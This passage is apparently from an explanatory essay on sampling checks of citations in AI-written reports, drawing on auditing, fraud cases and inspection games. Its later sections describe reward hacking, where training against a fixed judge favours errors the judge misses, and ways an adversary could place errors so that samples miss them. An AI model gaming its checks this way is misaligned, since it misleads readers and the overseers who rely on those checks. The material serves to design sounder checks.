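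If the gain and the loss were equal, the threshold would be 0.5 and the report would qualify at 0.58. But with p = 0.5, it would have qualified before the checks too. The rule shows how strong the evidence must be for a given decision, and a very low threshold can make checking pointless.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a similar rule for safety tests, in which testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur's rule allows an acceptable model to fail sometimes, whereas Bańka and Chudziak assume that a good document has no errors and always passes. The difference matters when checkers apply the formula to the 5 percent limit, because a report with eight wrong pairs is acceptable but has only a 27 percent chance of passing 60 checks. If acceptable reports had eight wrong pairs and unacceptable ones had 20, the predictive value at even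 odds would be 0.88 instead of 0.97.

Kaur's calculations also show that a clean result is much weaker evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a dangerous model fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent. A run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by about 14. If both rates are a tenth as high, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

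### What the formula leaves out

Bańka and Chudziak used the labels in their data as a perfect checker, but real checkers miss some errors, which raises q. If the tutoring report's checkers miss 30 percent of the errors they read, a report with two errors passes 80 percent of the time, and the predictive value falls from 0.58 to 0.56. The drop is small only because the sample was unlikely to include either error.

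The formula also counts every claim equally. The checkers have reduced this problem by examining the 20 key pairs in full, so the 0.58 applies only to the background pairs.

The constructed documents are a more serious limitation. Bańka and Chudziak chose the number of errors and made half the documents good at every length. In a real report, each added claim is another chance to make a mistake. If one claim in 200 contained a serious error and the errors were independent, a report with ten claims would have a 95 percent chance of containing no serious errors, while a report with 400 claims would have a 13 percent chance.

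In that case, checkers would learn nothing about the unchecked pairs from a clean sample. After 60 clean checks, the chance that the whole report was free of serious errors would rise from 13 to 18 percent, but only because those 60 pairs could no longer be wrong. Checkers can learn about the rest of a report from a clean sample only if some reports are better than others and they don't yet know which kind they have. That is usually true, because errors tend to occur together.

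### Errors that come in groups

Some documents have far more errors than others. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* found that of the 53 conference papers with invented citations, 49 had one or two and four had between 4 and 13. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, with seven of the references in one paper.

Errors also group by topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its citations on major depression but 28 percent on binge eating disorder and 29 percent on body dysmorphic disorder. Rao and colleagues found that 4.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to open on mathematics questions, compared with 17.4 percent on healthcare and medicine questions. These models are old, but error rates probably vary by subject in newer ones too.

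A misread source can cause the same error in several reports. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert's review of answers based on European heart guidelines. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

Such grouping doesn't weaken a random sample from a single report, but it matters when checkers take several pairs from each of several reports to learn about the system. If one pair in a report is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too, so each extra pair from that report adds less new information.

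Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of all the variation that lies between reports. If 5 percent of pairs are wrong overall and r is 0.2, finding one wrong pair in a report raises the chance that another pair from it is wrong to 24 percent. The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the estimated error rate. With m pairs from each report, it is approximately

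1 + (m − 1)r

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to the survey statistician Kish. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, showed that his formula can serve as a conservative value. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would be equally informative. For 60 checks and r = 0.2:

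| Reports | Pairs from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 20 | 3 | 1.4 | 43 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 1 | 60 | 12.8 | 5 |

So if the checkers take ten pairs from each of six reports, their 60 checks provide about as much information about the system as 21 independent checks. The 60 pairs from the tutoring report provide about as much as one pair from each of five reports.

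The value of r varies widely and has to come from data. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied whether AI answers name individual people, r was 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found an r of 0.077 among ten runs of an AI agent on the same fact. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), allowing for the grouping of questions by passage in a reading test made the standard error three times as large, a design effect of about nine. None of these studies measured errors in citations, so the 0.2 in the tutoring example is only an assumption. Checkers can estimate r for their own system by checking at least two pairs from each of many reports.

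Kaur warns that the equivalent number of checks is only a rough guide to what a clean result rules out. If checkers treated sixty clean pairs from six reports as 21 independent checks, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 13 percent. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each report its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With r = 0.2, the model gives a bound of about 9 percent. Sixty clean pairs from 60 different reports would give a bound of 4.9 percent.

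### Sampling across reports

To judge the system, the checkers first define which reports they want to draw a conclusion about, such as everything one version of the system wrote for schools this year. They then choose reports at random and pairs at random within each. If the reports differ in length, they can make each report's chance of selection proportional to its number of pairs, as auditors do with an item's dollar value, and take the same number of pairs from each report chosen. Every pair then has the same overall chance of being sampled.

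The heart-guideline study sampled across answers in this way. A verification system had accepted 14,274 claims, and an expert who reviewed 100 of them without seeing its verdicts found five wrong. But the sample oversampled claims that a second judge model had disputed, and 27 percent of these were wrong, compared with 2 percent of the others. After correcting for the oversampling, the study estimated an error rate of 3.2 percent, or about 452 claims, with a 95 percent interval from 95 to 963 claims.

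A low error rate among claims doesn't prove that most reports are good. Suppose one system gets 5 percent of the claims wrong in every report. Another writes nine flawless reports out of ten but gets half the claims wrong in the tenth. Both have an overall error rate of 5 percent. The second system's readers are usually safe but occasionally badly misled, and a random sample of six of its reports has a 53 percent chance of including none of the bad ones.

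To conclude that a system usually writes good reports, the checkers therefore have to count reports. If five randomly chosen reports are all good, they can be 95 percent confident that more than half of the system's reports are. To show that fewer than 10 percent are bad, they need 29 good reports in a row. They also need a way to judge each report. Making 60 checks per report would mean 1,740 checks, which would take 435 hours and still miss the errors in most reports that have only one or two. Checking the key pairs of all 29 reports would take a third of the time and catch the errors most likely to mislead readers.

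### When the system changes

A sample of a system's past reports supports a conclusion about future ones only if the system keeps working the same way. A new model may make different mistakes, and changing the instructions, search tool or search limit can matter just as much. Rao and colleagues found that 4.8 percent of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search seemed to be invented, compared with 13.3 percent in its deep research mode. In the PwC measurements, longer searches alone sharply reduced the share of GPT-5.4's facts that were supported.

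Auditors deal with the same problem when they rely on earlier tests of a company's controls. If they tested a control partway through the year, the FRC requires them to get evidence about significant changes since then and decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. For automated controls, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* allows auditors in some cases to rely on the previous year's tests without repeating them. SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, a guide for companies that use SAP's business software, recommends testing again about every three years and after any significant change to the settings.

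Three years is far too long to rely on one sample of a language model's reports, because providers often replace models within months. Checkers should record the model version, instructions and search settings with every report, and start a new sample when any of them changes. They can still use the old results to decide where to look for errors, but the upper bound from those results no longer applies.

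A change of subject can have the same effect as a change of model. Kaur notes that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on failures on other prompts, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two widely used safety tests were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Likewise, a good record on reports about school programmes is weak evidence about a report on drug doses.

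### Using the record and the new sample together

Checkers can estimate p, the share of sound reports, from a record of earlier reports instead of guessing it. Suppose 15 of 20 randomly chosen reports by the same version, on similar subjects, had no serious errors. With p = 0.75 and two errors in a bad report, 60 clean checks give a predictive value of 0.81, which is above the head teachers' threshold of 0.75.

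But 20 reports is a small sample, so the lower 95 percent bound on the share of sound reports is about 54 percent. Using that bound reduces the predictive value to 0.62, which is the value a cautious reader would use. The record may also be too favourable if nobody examined the earlier reports closely enough to find all their serious errors.

For error rates, the weight of the record depends on how similar the system's reports are. Under the beta-binomial model, a perfectly known long-run average counts for the same as 1/r − 1 checks of the new report. With r = 0.2, that is just four checks. If the system's average error rate is 2 percent and three of the 60 pairs in the new report are wrong, the combined estimate is

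(4 × 2% + 60 × 5%) / 64 = 4.8%

If r were only 0.02, the record would count as 49 checks and the estimate would be 3.7 percent. A long record can replace much of the checking only when the reports are all about equally good; otherwise, the checkers have to examine each new report.

They can build the record by saving the results of each sample, including errors that the authors later corrected. After ten reports with 60 checks each, they would have 600 results, which at r = 0.2 are equivalent to about 47 independent checks. If they also checked one random pair from each of 60 other reports, which would take 15 hours, they would learn more about the system from those 60 checks than from all 600.

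## Errors placed where the sample is likely to miss them

So far, nobody has been trying to get wrong pairs past the checkers. Now suppose that a salesperson for the tutoring company wants some false claims to survive, knows how the checkers work, and can edit the report before they see it. The result would be adversarially placed errors, which are errors whose position, form or number has been chosen by a person, or shaped by training, to escape checking.

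Random selection removes any advantage in choosing the position. If 20 of the 400 background pairs are wrong, a random sample of 60 misses all of them 3.6 percent of the time, wherever they are. The salesperson could put them in the dullest chapter or behind paywalls without changing that figure, because the share of possible samples that avoid 20 given pairs is the same for any 20 pairs on the list. This guarantee has three conditions:

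- Nobody can change the report or the list of pairs after the draw.
- Every pair has the same chance of selection, and the salesperson can't predict or influence the draw.
- The checkers recognise every error in the pairs they open.

The salesperson can still choose how many errors to place. Suppose the checkers would reject the whole report if they found one error, so either all the errors survive or none do. The average number that survive is then the number placed multiplied by the chance that the sample misses them all. This average is 0.85 for one error and 0.7 for 20 errors, and it reaches its maximum of 2.2 at six errors, which would all escape about 37 percent of the time. The salesperson therefore has good reason to place far fewer errors than the limit of 20 that the sample is designed to test.

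The second condition is easy to break by accident. The checkers might compute the random seed from the report's hash so that anyone can reproduce the draw. But a salesperson who knew this could keep making trivial edits, such as adding a space, and rerunning the draw until the sample missed every error. With 20 errors, this would take about 28 versions on average, which a computer could try in seconds. The seed should come from something nobody can know until the text is final, such as dice rolled in front of a witness.

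### A single harmful error

The guarantee covers only the number of errors, so it offers little protection when a single error can do serious damage. A sample of 60 misses a single wrong pair 85 percent of the time. Setting the limit at 5 percent assumes that no single background pair matters much, and a salesperson would look for one that does.

The checkers' main defence is to examine every key pair, but whoever wrote or edited the report may know better than the checkers which claims the schools will act on. The checkers might leave a set-up cost off their list of key pairs, for example, if it appears only once, in the chapter on staffing. They are less likely to miss such claims if two people trace the argument separately. They can also examine background pairs at a higher rate where an error would do more harm, and the inspection game below shows how to set that rate.

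### Predictable selection and the HealthSouth fraud

Haphazard checkers tend to skip the same kinds of source, and an opponent who knows their habits can put errors where they never look.

Auditors take a similar risk when they examine only items above a certain size. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* of March 2003, HealthSouth, one of the largest American healthcare companies, had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Its accounting staff balanced the false income with false assets in the books of many of its roughly 1,800 facilities. The SEC alleged that HealthSouth knew its auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar threshold, and was careful to keep the false additions below it. The staff also varied the amounts between facilities, because equal increases would have looked suspicious.

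Another SEC *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, against five of the accounting staff, repeats the allegation about the threshold. It also alleges that one manager's accounts received false entries totaling up to about $80 million a quarter, divided among many accounts. Spread evenly over 1,800 facilities, that would be only about $44,000 each.

Random selection would have been much harder to evade. By the middle of 2002, the SEC alleged, about a third of the company's reported property, plant and equipment was false. If the auditors had selected ten dollars at random from that account, the chance of including at least one false dollar would have been about 98 percent. Splitting the false amount into small entries would not have changed that chance, because the number of false dollars would have stayed the same.

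These are allegations in civil complaints, but much of the case has other support. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CEO Accused of Huge Fraud* reported that 14 of the 16 people charged by then had pleaded guilty. The newspaper's *HealthSouth in Settlement With SEC* later reported that HealthSouth had agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charges, and put the overstatement at $2.7 billion after further investigation. The founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said he had been unaware of the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on all criminal counts, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Poised to File Civil Charges Against Scrushy*.

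The auditors had also received a warning that didn't depend on sampling. According to CFO, a publication for finance executives, an anonymous shareholder told the auditing firm, Ernst & Young, about alleged bookkeeping violations in a November 1998 memo. HealthSouth's top lawyer reportedly promised an internal investigation, but a congressional committee found no record of one. People checking a report should follow up specific complaints from readers, even if the random sample is clean.

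### Evidence that looks right when checked

Even if the auditors had sampled a false HealthSouth entry, they would still have had to recognise it as false. The SEC alleged that when the auditors questioned one addition, the staff altered a genuine invoice for a similar amount from another facility to match it. When the auditors asked for lists of assets, the staff replaced the label on the false entries, "AP Summary", with the names of specific assets that the facilities did not have.

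Convincing false evidence violates the condition that checkers recognise every error they open. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, warns that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not expected to be experts in doing so. If people collude, an auditor may do everything properly and still be persuaded by false evidence.

For an AI-written report, the salesperson could supply an altered copy of a study or publish a web page that supports a false claim. The report might also cite three articles that all repeat one company's press release. More checks of the same kind would not help. The checkers need evidence that the author doesn't control, so they should get each study from its publisher and trace important figures to their original source. They should also be careful with the research system's logs of what it read, because someone who can edit the report may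 be able to edit the logs.

### Padding, false weights and gaps in the list

The salesperson can also make errors harder to find by adding true claims. Adding 400 easily verified pairs to the background list, for a total of 800, would raise the chance that a sample of 60 misses all 20 errors from 3.6 percent to about 21 percent. Every pair still has the same chance of selection, but the longer list lowers that chance. Bańka and Chudziak's warning about dilution applies even more strongly when someone adds the claims on purpose. The checkers can require the author to cut padding, and they should state the limit as a number of errors instead of a rate, because a 5 percent limit would allow 40 errors in a list of 800 pairs.

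In a weighted sample, an author can also try to make an important claim look minor. The main protection is to set the weights independently of the author, but even weights set in good faith can be wrong.

A sample of the list can't catch errors outside the list. The salesperson could put a false price in a table that the extraction software doesn't read, remove the citation from a false claim, or leave out unfavourable trials. To catch the false price, the checkers should compare the list with the finished report, including its tables and captions. The separate sample of uncited claims helps catch the false claim, and the sample of relevant sources helps catch the missing trials.

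Auditors have a similar problem with journal entries, the records that put amounts into the accounts. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to obtain evidence that their list of entries is complete. Managers can also adjust the figures in the financial statements directly, and an auditor who samples only routine entries would miss those adjustments.

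### How auditing standards respond to fraud

The PCAOB and the IAASB both warn that procedures that are good at finding mistakes may not find fraud. Their main answer to predictable selection is to make some of the work unpredictable. In *AS 2301*, its standard on responding to risks of misstatement, the PCAOB tells auditors to vary their procedures from year to year. They can test accounts they would normally leave alone, arrive unannounced, or select items that are smaller than usual or "otherwise outside customary selection parameters". At HealthSouth, selecting such items would have meant questioning some additions below the threshold.

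The revised IAASB standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, also requires some unpredictability. It suggests using different sampling methods, dividing the population into different groups, and using software to check every item for anomalies. Checkers can do the same with reports from one system. They might stratify by chapter one month and by type of source the next, provided they still choose at random within each group.

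Auditors also look for entries with features common in fraud. The PCAOB lists entries made at the end of the period with little explanation, entries by people who don't usually make them, and amounts that are round numbers. For the tutoring report, the checkers could look at claims added in the last revision, or at figures much more favourable to the programme than the others. These checks supplement the random sample. A clean result from them is not evidence about the other pairs, and a clever opponent would avoid the features on any published list.

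If auditors find what may be fraud, they have to widen their inquiry. The PCAOB directs them to consider the amount of a misstatement and also its cause, which may be fraud, carelessness or a misunderstood instruction (AS 2315, paragraph .27). The IAASB requires them to find out what happened and what it means for the rest of the audit, and to reconsider both what managers have said and the evidence already collected.

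Suppose the 60 sampled pairs include one quotation that someone has altered to favour the programme. Because the draw was random, the checkers can still estimate that about seven of the 400 pairs contain errors like this one. But they now have reason to doubt the other 59 results. If they checked any of those pairs against source copies that the same person supplied, they should get new copies and recheck those pairs before doing anything else.

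### The inspection game

Neither board specifies how unpredictable an audit should be, and the IAASB leaves this to the auditor's judgment. Game theory offers a way to calculate it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control problems in the 1960s and surveys applications that include auditing. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, needed because the other side can choose its violation with the inspector's plan in mind. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the goal as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the other side to comply.

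In a classic game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. Suppose, for example, that a supplier delivers two reports, one after the other, and the checkers have time to examine only one. The supplier gains 1 if a bad report gets through, loses 1 if the checkers catch it, and gains nothing if both reports are good. The checkers examine the first report with probability p, and the supplier sees whether they do.

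If the first report is bad, the supplier's average gain is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. If the supplier waits, the average gain is p, because the supplier sends a bad second report only if the checkers have used their check and can't catch it. The checkers do best by making the two gains equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an average gain of 1/3 for the supplier. If the checkers can hide whether they have used their check, they can toss a coin to choose a report, and a single bad report then gains the supplier nothing on average. Checkers who examine a series of reports should therefore keep their choices secret until the supplier has delivered the last one.

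Within one report, the opponent chooses a pair instead of a period. Suppose an error in any of 20 background pairs would do 10 units of harm, and an error in any of the other 380 would do 1 unit. The salesperson knows the checkers' sampling plan but not which pairs they will draw, and places one error in a pair where the harm multiplied by the chance of being missed is highest.

Under uniform sampling, the checkers miss any given pair 85 percent of the time. An error in a heavy pair does 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 units of harm on average, compared with 0.85 for a light pair, so the salesperson chooses a heavy one. The checkers can reduce the maximum by moving checks from light pairs to heavy ones until the two products are equal. If they check each heavy pair with probability a and each light pair with probability b, they need

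10(1 − a) = 1 − b

and, to use exactly 60 checks,

20a + 380b = 60

Calling the common product v gives a = 1 − v/10 and b = 1 − v. The second equation then becomes 400 − 382v = 60, so v is 0.89, a is 0.91 and b is 0.11. Here is how this plan compares with two others:

| Plan for 60 checks | Chance of checking a heavy pair | Chance of checking a light pair | Expected harm, error in a heavy pair | Expected harm, error in a light pair |
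|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 15% | 15% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Equal products | 91% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| All heavy pairs, 40 light pairs | 100% | 10.5% | 0 | 0.895 |

To carry out the plan with equal products, the checkers examine 18 heavy pairs about 78 percent of the time and 19 otherwise. They use their remaining checks on light pairs, and choose the pairs within each group at random.

No plan with 60 checks can guarantee a lower figure. The salesperson could choose where to put the error at random, picking each light pair with probability 1/382 and each heavy pair with a tenth of that. Every pair would then contribute 1/382 of a unit to the expected harm. Sixty checks would remove 60/382 and leave 340/382, or 0.89, whichever pairs the checkers examined.

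Examining all 20 heavy pairs, in line with the PCAOB's rule about examining the most important items in full, is almost as good as the best possible plan, at 0.895, and much easier to explain to the head teachers. The checkers can also publish their probabilities, since the calculation already assumes that the salesperson knows them. Making a plan public may even help. An abstract for a talk by von Stengel, from the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, describes how an inspector in a repeated game can get the other side to comply by committing to a strategy while inspections remain.

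### One error or many

The products cannot always be equal. Take the weights from the earlier plan, in which eight pairs had 20 points, 112 had 5 points and 280 had 1 point. With 60 checks, the results against one error are:

| Plan | 20-point pairs checked | 5-point pairs checked | 1-point pairs checked | Highest expected harm from one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 15% | 15% | 15% | 17 points |
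| In proportion to weight | 100% | 30% | 6% | 3.5 points |
| Best against one error | 87% | 47% | None | 2.6 points |

The best plan checks none of the 1-point pairs, because an error there can do only 1 point of harm even if the checkers are certain to miss it. But a salesperson who expected this plan could make all 280 of them wrong with no risk of discovery. The plan also violates the PCAOB rule that every item should have a chance of selection.

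Selection in proportion to weight is safer when nobody knows how many errors an opponent will place. It leaves slightly more expected harm from one error, but it has about a 95 percent chance of finding 50 points of error, however the opponent divides them. The inspection game is most useful for deciding what to do about a few serious errors, after the checkers have set aside enough checks to detect widespread ones.

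### When a heavy pair has a light label

The calculation also relies heavily on correct labels. If the checkers mislabel one of the 20 heavy pairs as light, they would check it with a probability of only about 0.11, so an error in it would do about 8.9 units of harm on average. That is slightly more than the 8.5 units under uniform sampling, which doesn't use labels.

Checking enough of the light group to bring the figure for the mislabelled pair down to 5 units would take about 190 checks, half of all the light pairs. A second person could instead review all 380 light labels, at 20 seconds each, in a little over two hours, roughly the time needed for eight checks. That would leave 52 checks, and the highest expected harm under the best plan would rise from 0.89 to 0.91, which is a small increase if the review finds even one heavy pair wrongly labelled light.

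Without seeing the first label, the reviewer should ask what a school might do if the claim were false. The reviewer should also look for labels that are too high, because these use up checks.

### Training against a fixed check

Errors can end up where a check misses them without anyone planning it. Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs, for example with human raters or a judge model, and reinforcing the behaviour that scores well. If the scoring always misses the same kind of error, training does not penalise that kind and may favour it.

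Suppose a developer's judge catches 95 percent of citations to irrelevant pages but only 20 percent of claims that drop an important qualification. A model could write the 400 background pairs in either of two ways:

| | Habit A | Habit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairs | 10 irrelevant pages | 20 dropped qualifications |
| Errors the judge catches, on average | 9.5 | 4 |
| Chance that 60 randomly chosen pairs pass the judge | 21% | 54% |

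If the developer rewards reports with fewer detected errors, training will favour habit B, even though it produces twice as many errors. Going by the judge's results, the model would appear to have improved. If the people checking the report use the same judge on their random sample, the report with more errors is also more likely to pass.

This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone. The developer would get the same result by testing two finished models with this judge and releasing the one that scored better. Human raters can have the same effect if they check that a link opens and looks relevant but rarely read far enough to notice a missing condition.

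Measurements from 2026 are consistent with this kind of selection, but they don't show that it happened. In PwC's measurements and Zhang and colleagues' study of medical guidelines, models did well on the features that are easiest to check, working links and genuine quotations, and much worse on fully supporting their claims. But finding a working link or copying a quotation is also easier than fully supporting a claim, so a model might show the same gap without any training against a judge. Both studies tested finished models, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

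A direct test would train several copies of one model, each against a different judge. People who didn't know which copy had written which report would check random samples from all of them. If training against a fixed check is responsible, each copy should make more of the errors that its own judge misses than the other copies do. Comparing each copy with the original model would show whether those errors had become more common or had only remained while others disappeared.

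People who use reports can look for a similar sign. If a new version of a system gets half as many flags from the judge, but human checkers find just as many errors in random samples from both versions, the new version has become better at passing the judge without becoming more accurate. This comparison only works if the checkers don't see the judge's verdicts, and they should preferably look for errors that the judge handles badly. If the judge always misses the same kind of error, choosing different pairs doesn't help, so the checkers need to vary the type of check, for example by reading the full source in some cases and searching for contrary evidence in others.

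In auditing, intent separates fraud from error, but the PCAOB notes that auditors don't decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. Checkers likewise don't have to settle whether a model meant to deceive anyone, but they need to know where the errors came from, because the source determines how far to extend the search. If the salesperson planted the errors, the checkers should examine everything that person could have edited. If training produced them, any report by the same version of the model may contain the same kind of error, including reports that passed earlier samples.

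## Changing the evidence and the incentives so that small samples catch more

If the checkers choose pairs at random, they have to read 380 of the 400 to have a 95 percent chance of catching one particular wrong pair. They can do better only by changing how the report presents its evidence, what the author loses when they find an error, or how much the conclusion depends on any one claim.

### Cheaper checks

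A check on the tutoring report takes 15 minutes, and much of that probably goes on finding the right passage in a long source. The author can save the checkers this search by quoting the exact sentence each claim relies on and giving its page or paragraph number. The 60 background checks take 15 hours, and faster checks would let the checkers do more in the same time:

| Minutes per check | Checks in 15 hours | Upper bound if all pass | Chance of catching a single error |
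|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 18 wrong pairs | 15% |
| 7.5 | 120 | 8 wrong pairs | 30% |
| 5 | 180 | 4 wrong pairs | 45% |
| 2.25 | 400 | None | 100% |

Halving the time per check cuts the upper bound by more than half and doubles the chance of catching a single error. At a little over five minutes a check, the checkers could do the 169 checks needed to reach the head teachers' threshold of 0.75 for the predictive value of a pass. At 2.25 minutes, they could read every pair instead of a sample.

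Placing each citation directly after the claim it supports also saves time, because checkers don't have to compare every claim in a sentence with every source listed at the end. If a claim needs two sources, the author can state which part each one supports.

Limiting length works as well as speeding up the check. If the author cuts the background list from 400 pairs to 200, 60 clean checks again leave an upper bound of eight wrong pairs, and the chance of catching a single error is again 30 percent. The limit should apply to the number of claims rather than words, because an author with a word limit may drop the qualifications that make a claim accurate.

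The author can also supply a map that lists the claims each recommendation depends on. Without one, the checkers have to trace these dependencies themselves to find the 20 key pairs. But they shouldn't rely on the author's map alone, because a weak claim left off it would have a 15 percent chance of being checked instead of 100 percent. One test of the map is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the report and ask whether the recommendation follows from the listed claims. If the recommendation doesn't follow, the map is incomplete. If it does, the author may be able to cut many of the claims that aren't on the map.

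### True quotations that mislead

An exact quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph of the source undercuts it, for example by reporting that a gain in test scores disappeared a year later. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the source, so people should spend their time reading the text around them.

Halving the time per check gains nothing if the quicker check misses half the errors. The checkers could do 120 quick checks instead of 60 full ones, but their chance of catching a single error would still be 0.30 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Checking the quotation alone also can't catch errors that only the surrounding text reveals. As a compromise, the checkers could spend five hours reading 20 sampled sources thoroughly and ten hours on 80 quick checks. Even if they find no faults in the 20 thorough readings, up to 54 of the 400 pairs could still have faults that only such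 a reading would reveal.

A set of true quotations can also mislead. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe this problem in experiments where people argued for opposite answers to a question before a human judge. A dishonest debater could make correct claims that were misleading together, and the opponent, who had to dispute a single claim, had no false one to choose. The researchers added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported as a whole. Checkers can do something similar by listing each paragraph's conclusion as a separate item and asking whether the paragraph's quotations justify it.

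### Making errors costly for the producer

If the checkers can't find most single errors, they may still be able to make them unprofitable. Let g be what the producer gains from an error that the checkers miss, F what the producer loses if they find it, and d the chance that they find it. On average, the error brings the producer

(1 − d)g − dF

This is negative, so that the error doesn't pay, when

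dF > (1 − d)g

or, equivalently, when F is greater than g(1 − d)/d. With 60 checks from 400 pairs, d is 15 percent for a single error, so the loss has to be more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the gain. If a false claim would bring the tutoring company $30,000, the company would have to lose more than $170,000 when the checkers find it. Halving the time per check would raise d to 30 percent and lower the required loss to $70,000.

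A penalty that deters one error also deters several, if the company loses all the gains and pays the penalty when any error is found. Without a penalty, six was the salesperson's best number of errors. Six errors could gain six times as much as one, but all six go undetected only about 37 percent of the time, so a penalty of about 3.5 times the gain from one error is enough to deter them.

For a vendor, the loss could include a refund, a payment set by the contract, and future sales. The schools could withhold part of the price until the checks are complete, so they don't have to recover it later. But a vendor with only $50,000 can't lose $170,000, whatever the contract requires. Losing future sales won't deter a vendor that is about to close or can start again under another name.

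Large penalties also fall on honest vendors. A report with eight wrong pairs is within the checkers' limit, but a sample of 60 will include at least one of them 73 percent of the time. If every error cost $170,000, a careful vendor would charge far more or refuse the work. The schools should therefore reserve the largest penalty for errors that are hard to make innocently, such as an altered quotation.

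A smaller penalty can still encourage vendors to take care. Suppose 5 percent of pairs are wrong and the vendor can check a pair for $7.50, so finding an error costs the vendor $150 on average. The schools' checkers would find that error only 15 percent of the time, so checking first saves the vendor money if the penalty for each error they find is more than $150/0.15, or $1,000.

Developers can apply the same calculation when they train a model. Suppose they want to deduct one point for every wrong pair but can check only 15 percent of pairs. If they deduct 1/0.15, or 6.7 points, for each error they find, the average deduction is still one point per error. The deductions will vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points per error, so training will probably need more examples. If a school instead fines the vendor for a false claim after training, the model will keep producing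 similar claims until someone retrains or replaces it.

If checkers recognise 70 percent of the errors in the items they open, d falls from 15 to 10.5 percent and the required loss rises to 8.5 times the gain. If they never recognise a certain kind of error, d is zero for that kind, so dF is also zero and no penalty, however large, can deter it.

Training against such a checker can make the output worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems while a weaker, fixed model judged its solutions. As training continued, the judge's scores rose but the share of correct answers fell. A larger penalty for rejected answers would not have fixed this, because the judge was accepting wrong answers.

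### Proofs in which an error cannot stay local

Mathematicians can write a proof so that a single error changes many parts of it. For example, ten numbers can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial whose highest power is at most nine. The author writes down the polynomial's values at 1,000 points instead of the ten numbers. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than nine points, so changing even one of the ten numbers changes at least 991 of the 1,000 values. Someone who compares the original and changed values at one random point will notice the change more than 99 percent of the time.

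A probabilistically checkable proof extends this idea to a whole argument. The author turns the rules of the proof into equations and encodes the solution in a similar way. The checker then reads a few random places and tests whether they are consistent with the equations and with one another. A correct proof passes every test. If the statement is false, anything the author writes will fail at least a fixed share of the tests, even if the author ignores the encoding rules.

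According to the PCP theorem, such an encoding exists for every problem whose solutions a computer can verify efficiently. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which reading three random bits is a meaningful check. Repeating the test makes it reliable. If a false proof fails at least 10 percent of the tests, 29 random tests will expose it about 95 percent of the time, however long the original argument was.

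Nobody knows how to encode ordinary written evidence like this. Computers can turn the steps of a formal proof into equations because those steps follow exact rules, but there is no equation for whether a trial with volunteers supports a claim about all pupils. Repeating every claim ten times wouldn't help either, because the false claim would still make up the same share of the list.

Besides the lack of suitable software, there is a theoretical obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box, which gives answers without revealing how it reaches them. They treat human judgement as such a black box. A related proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, described in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), shows that no method of questioning a single untrusted author can efficiently verify every such computation.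 If the black box's answers are unrelated and the conclusion needs all of them to be right, the checker has to verify every one.

### Conclusions that survive a few errors

Random checks work for conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues call such computations robust and give ways to verify them. As in the rule of three, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the largest share of wrong answers that would leave the conclusion unchanged. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

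Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show that when an author claims a wider margin of support, fewer papers need checking. Suppose people will accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and an author asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers the author counts as support must be wrong or misrepresented. Checking one of them at random therefore has at least a 25 percent chance of exposing the problem, and checking 11 has about a 96 percent chance. But if the author asserts that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper can reverse the majority, so someone has to check all 50.

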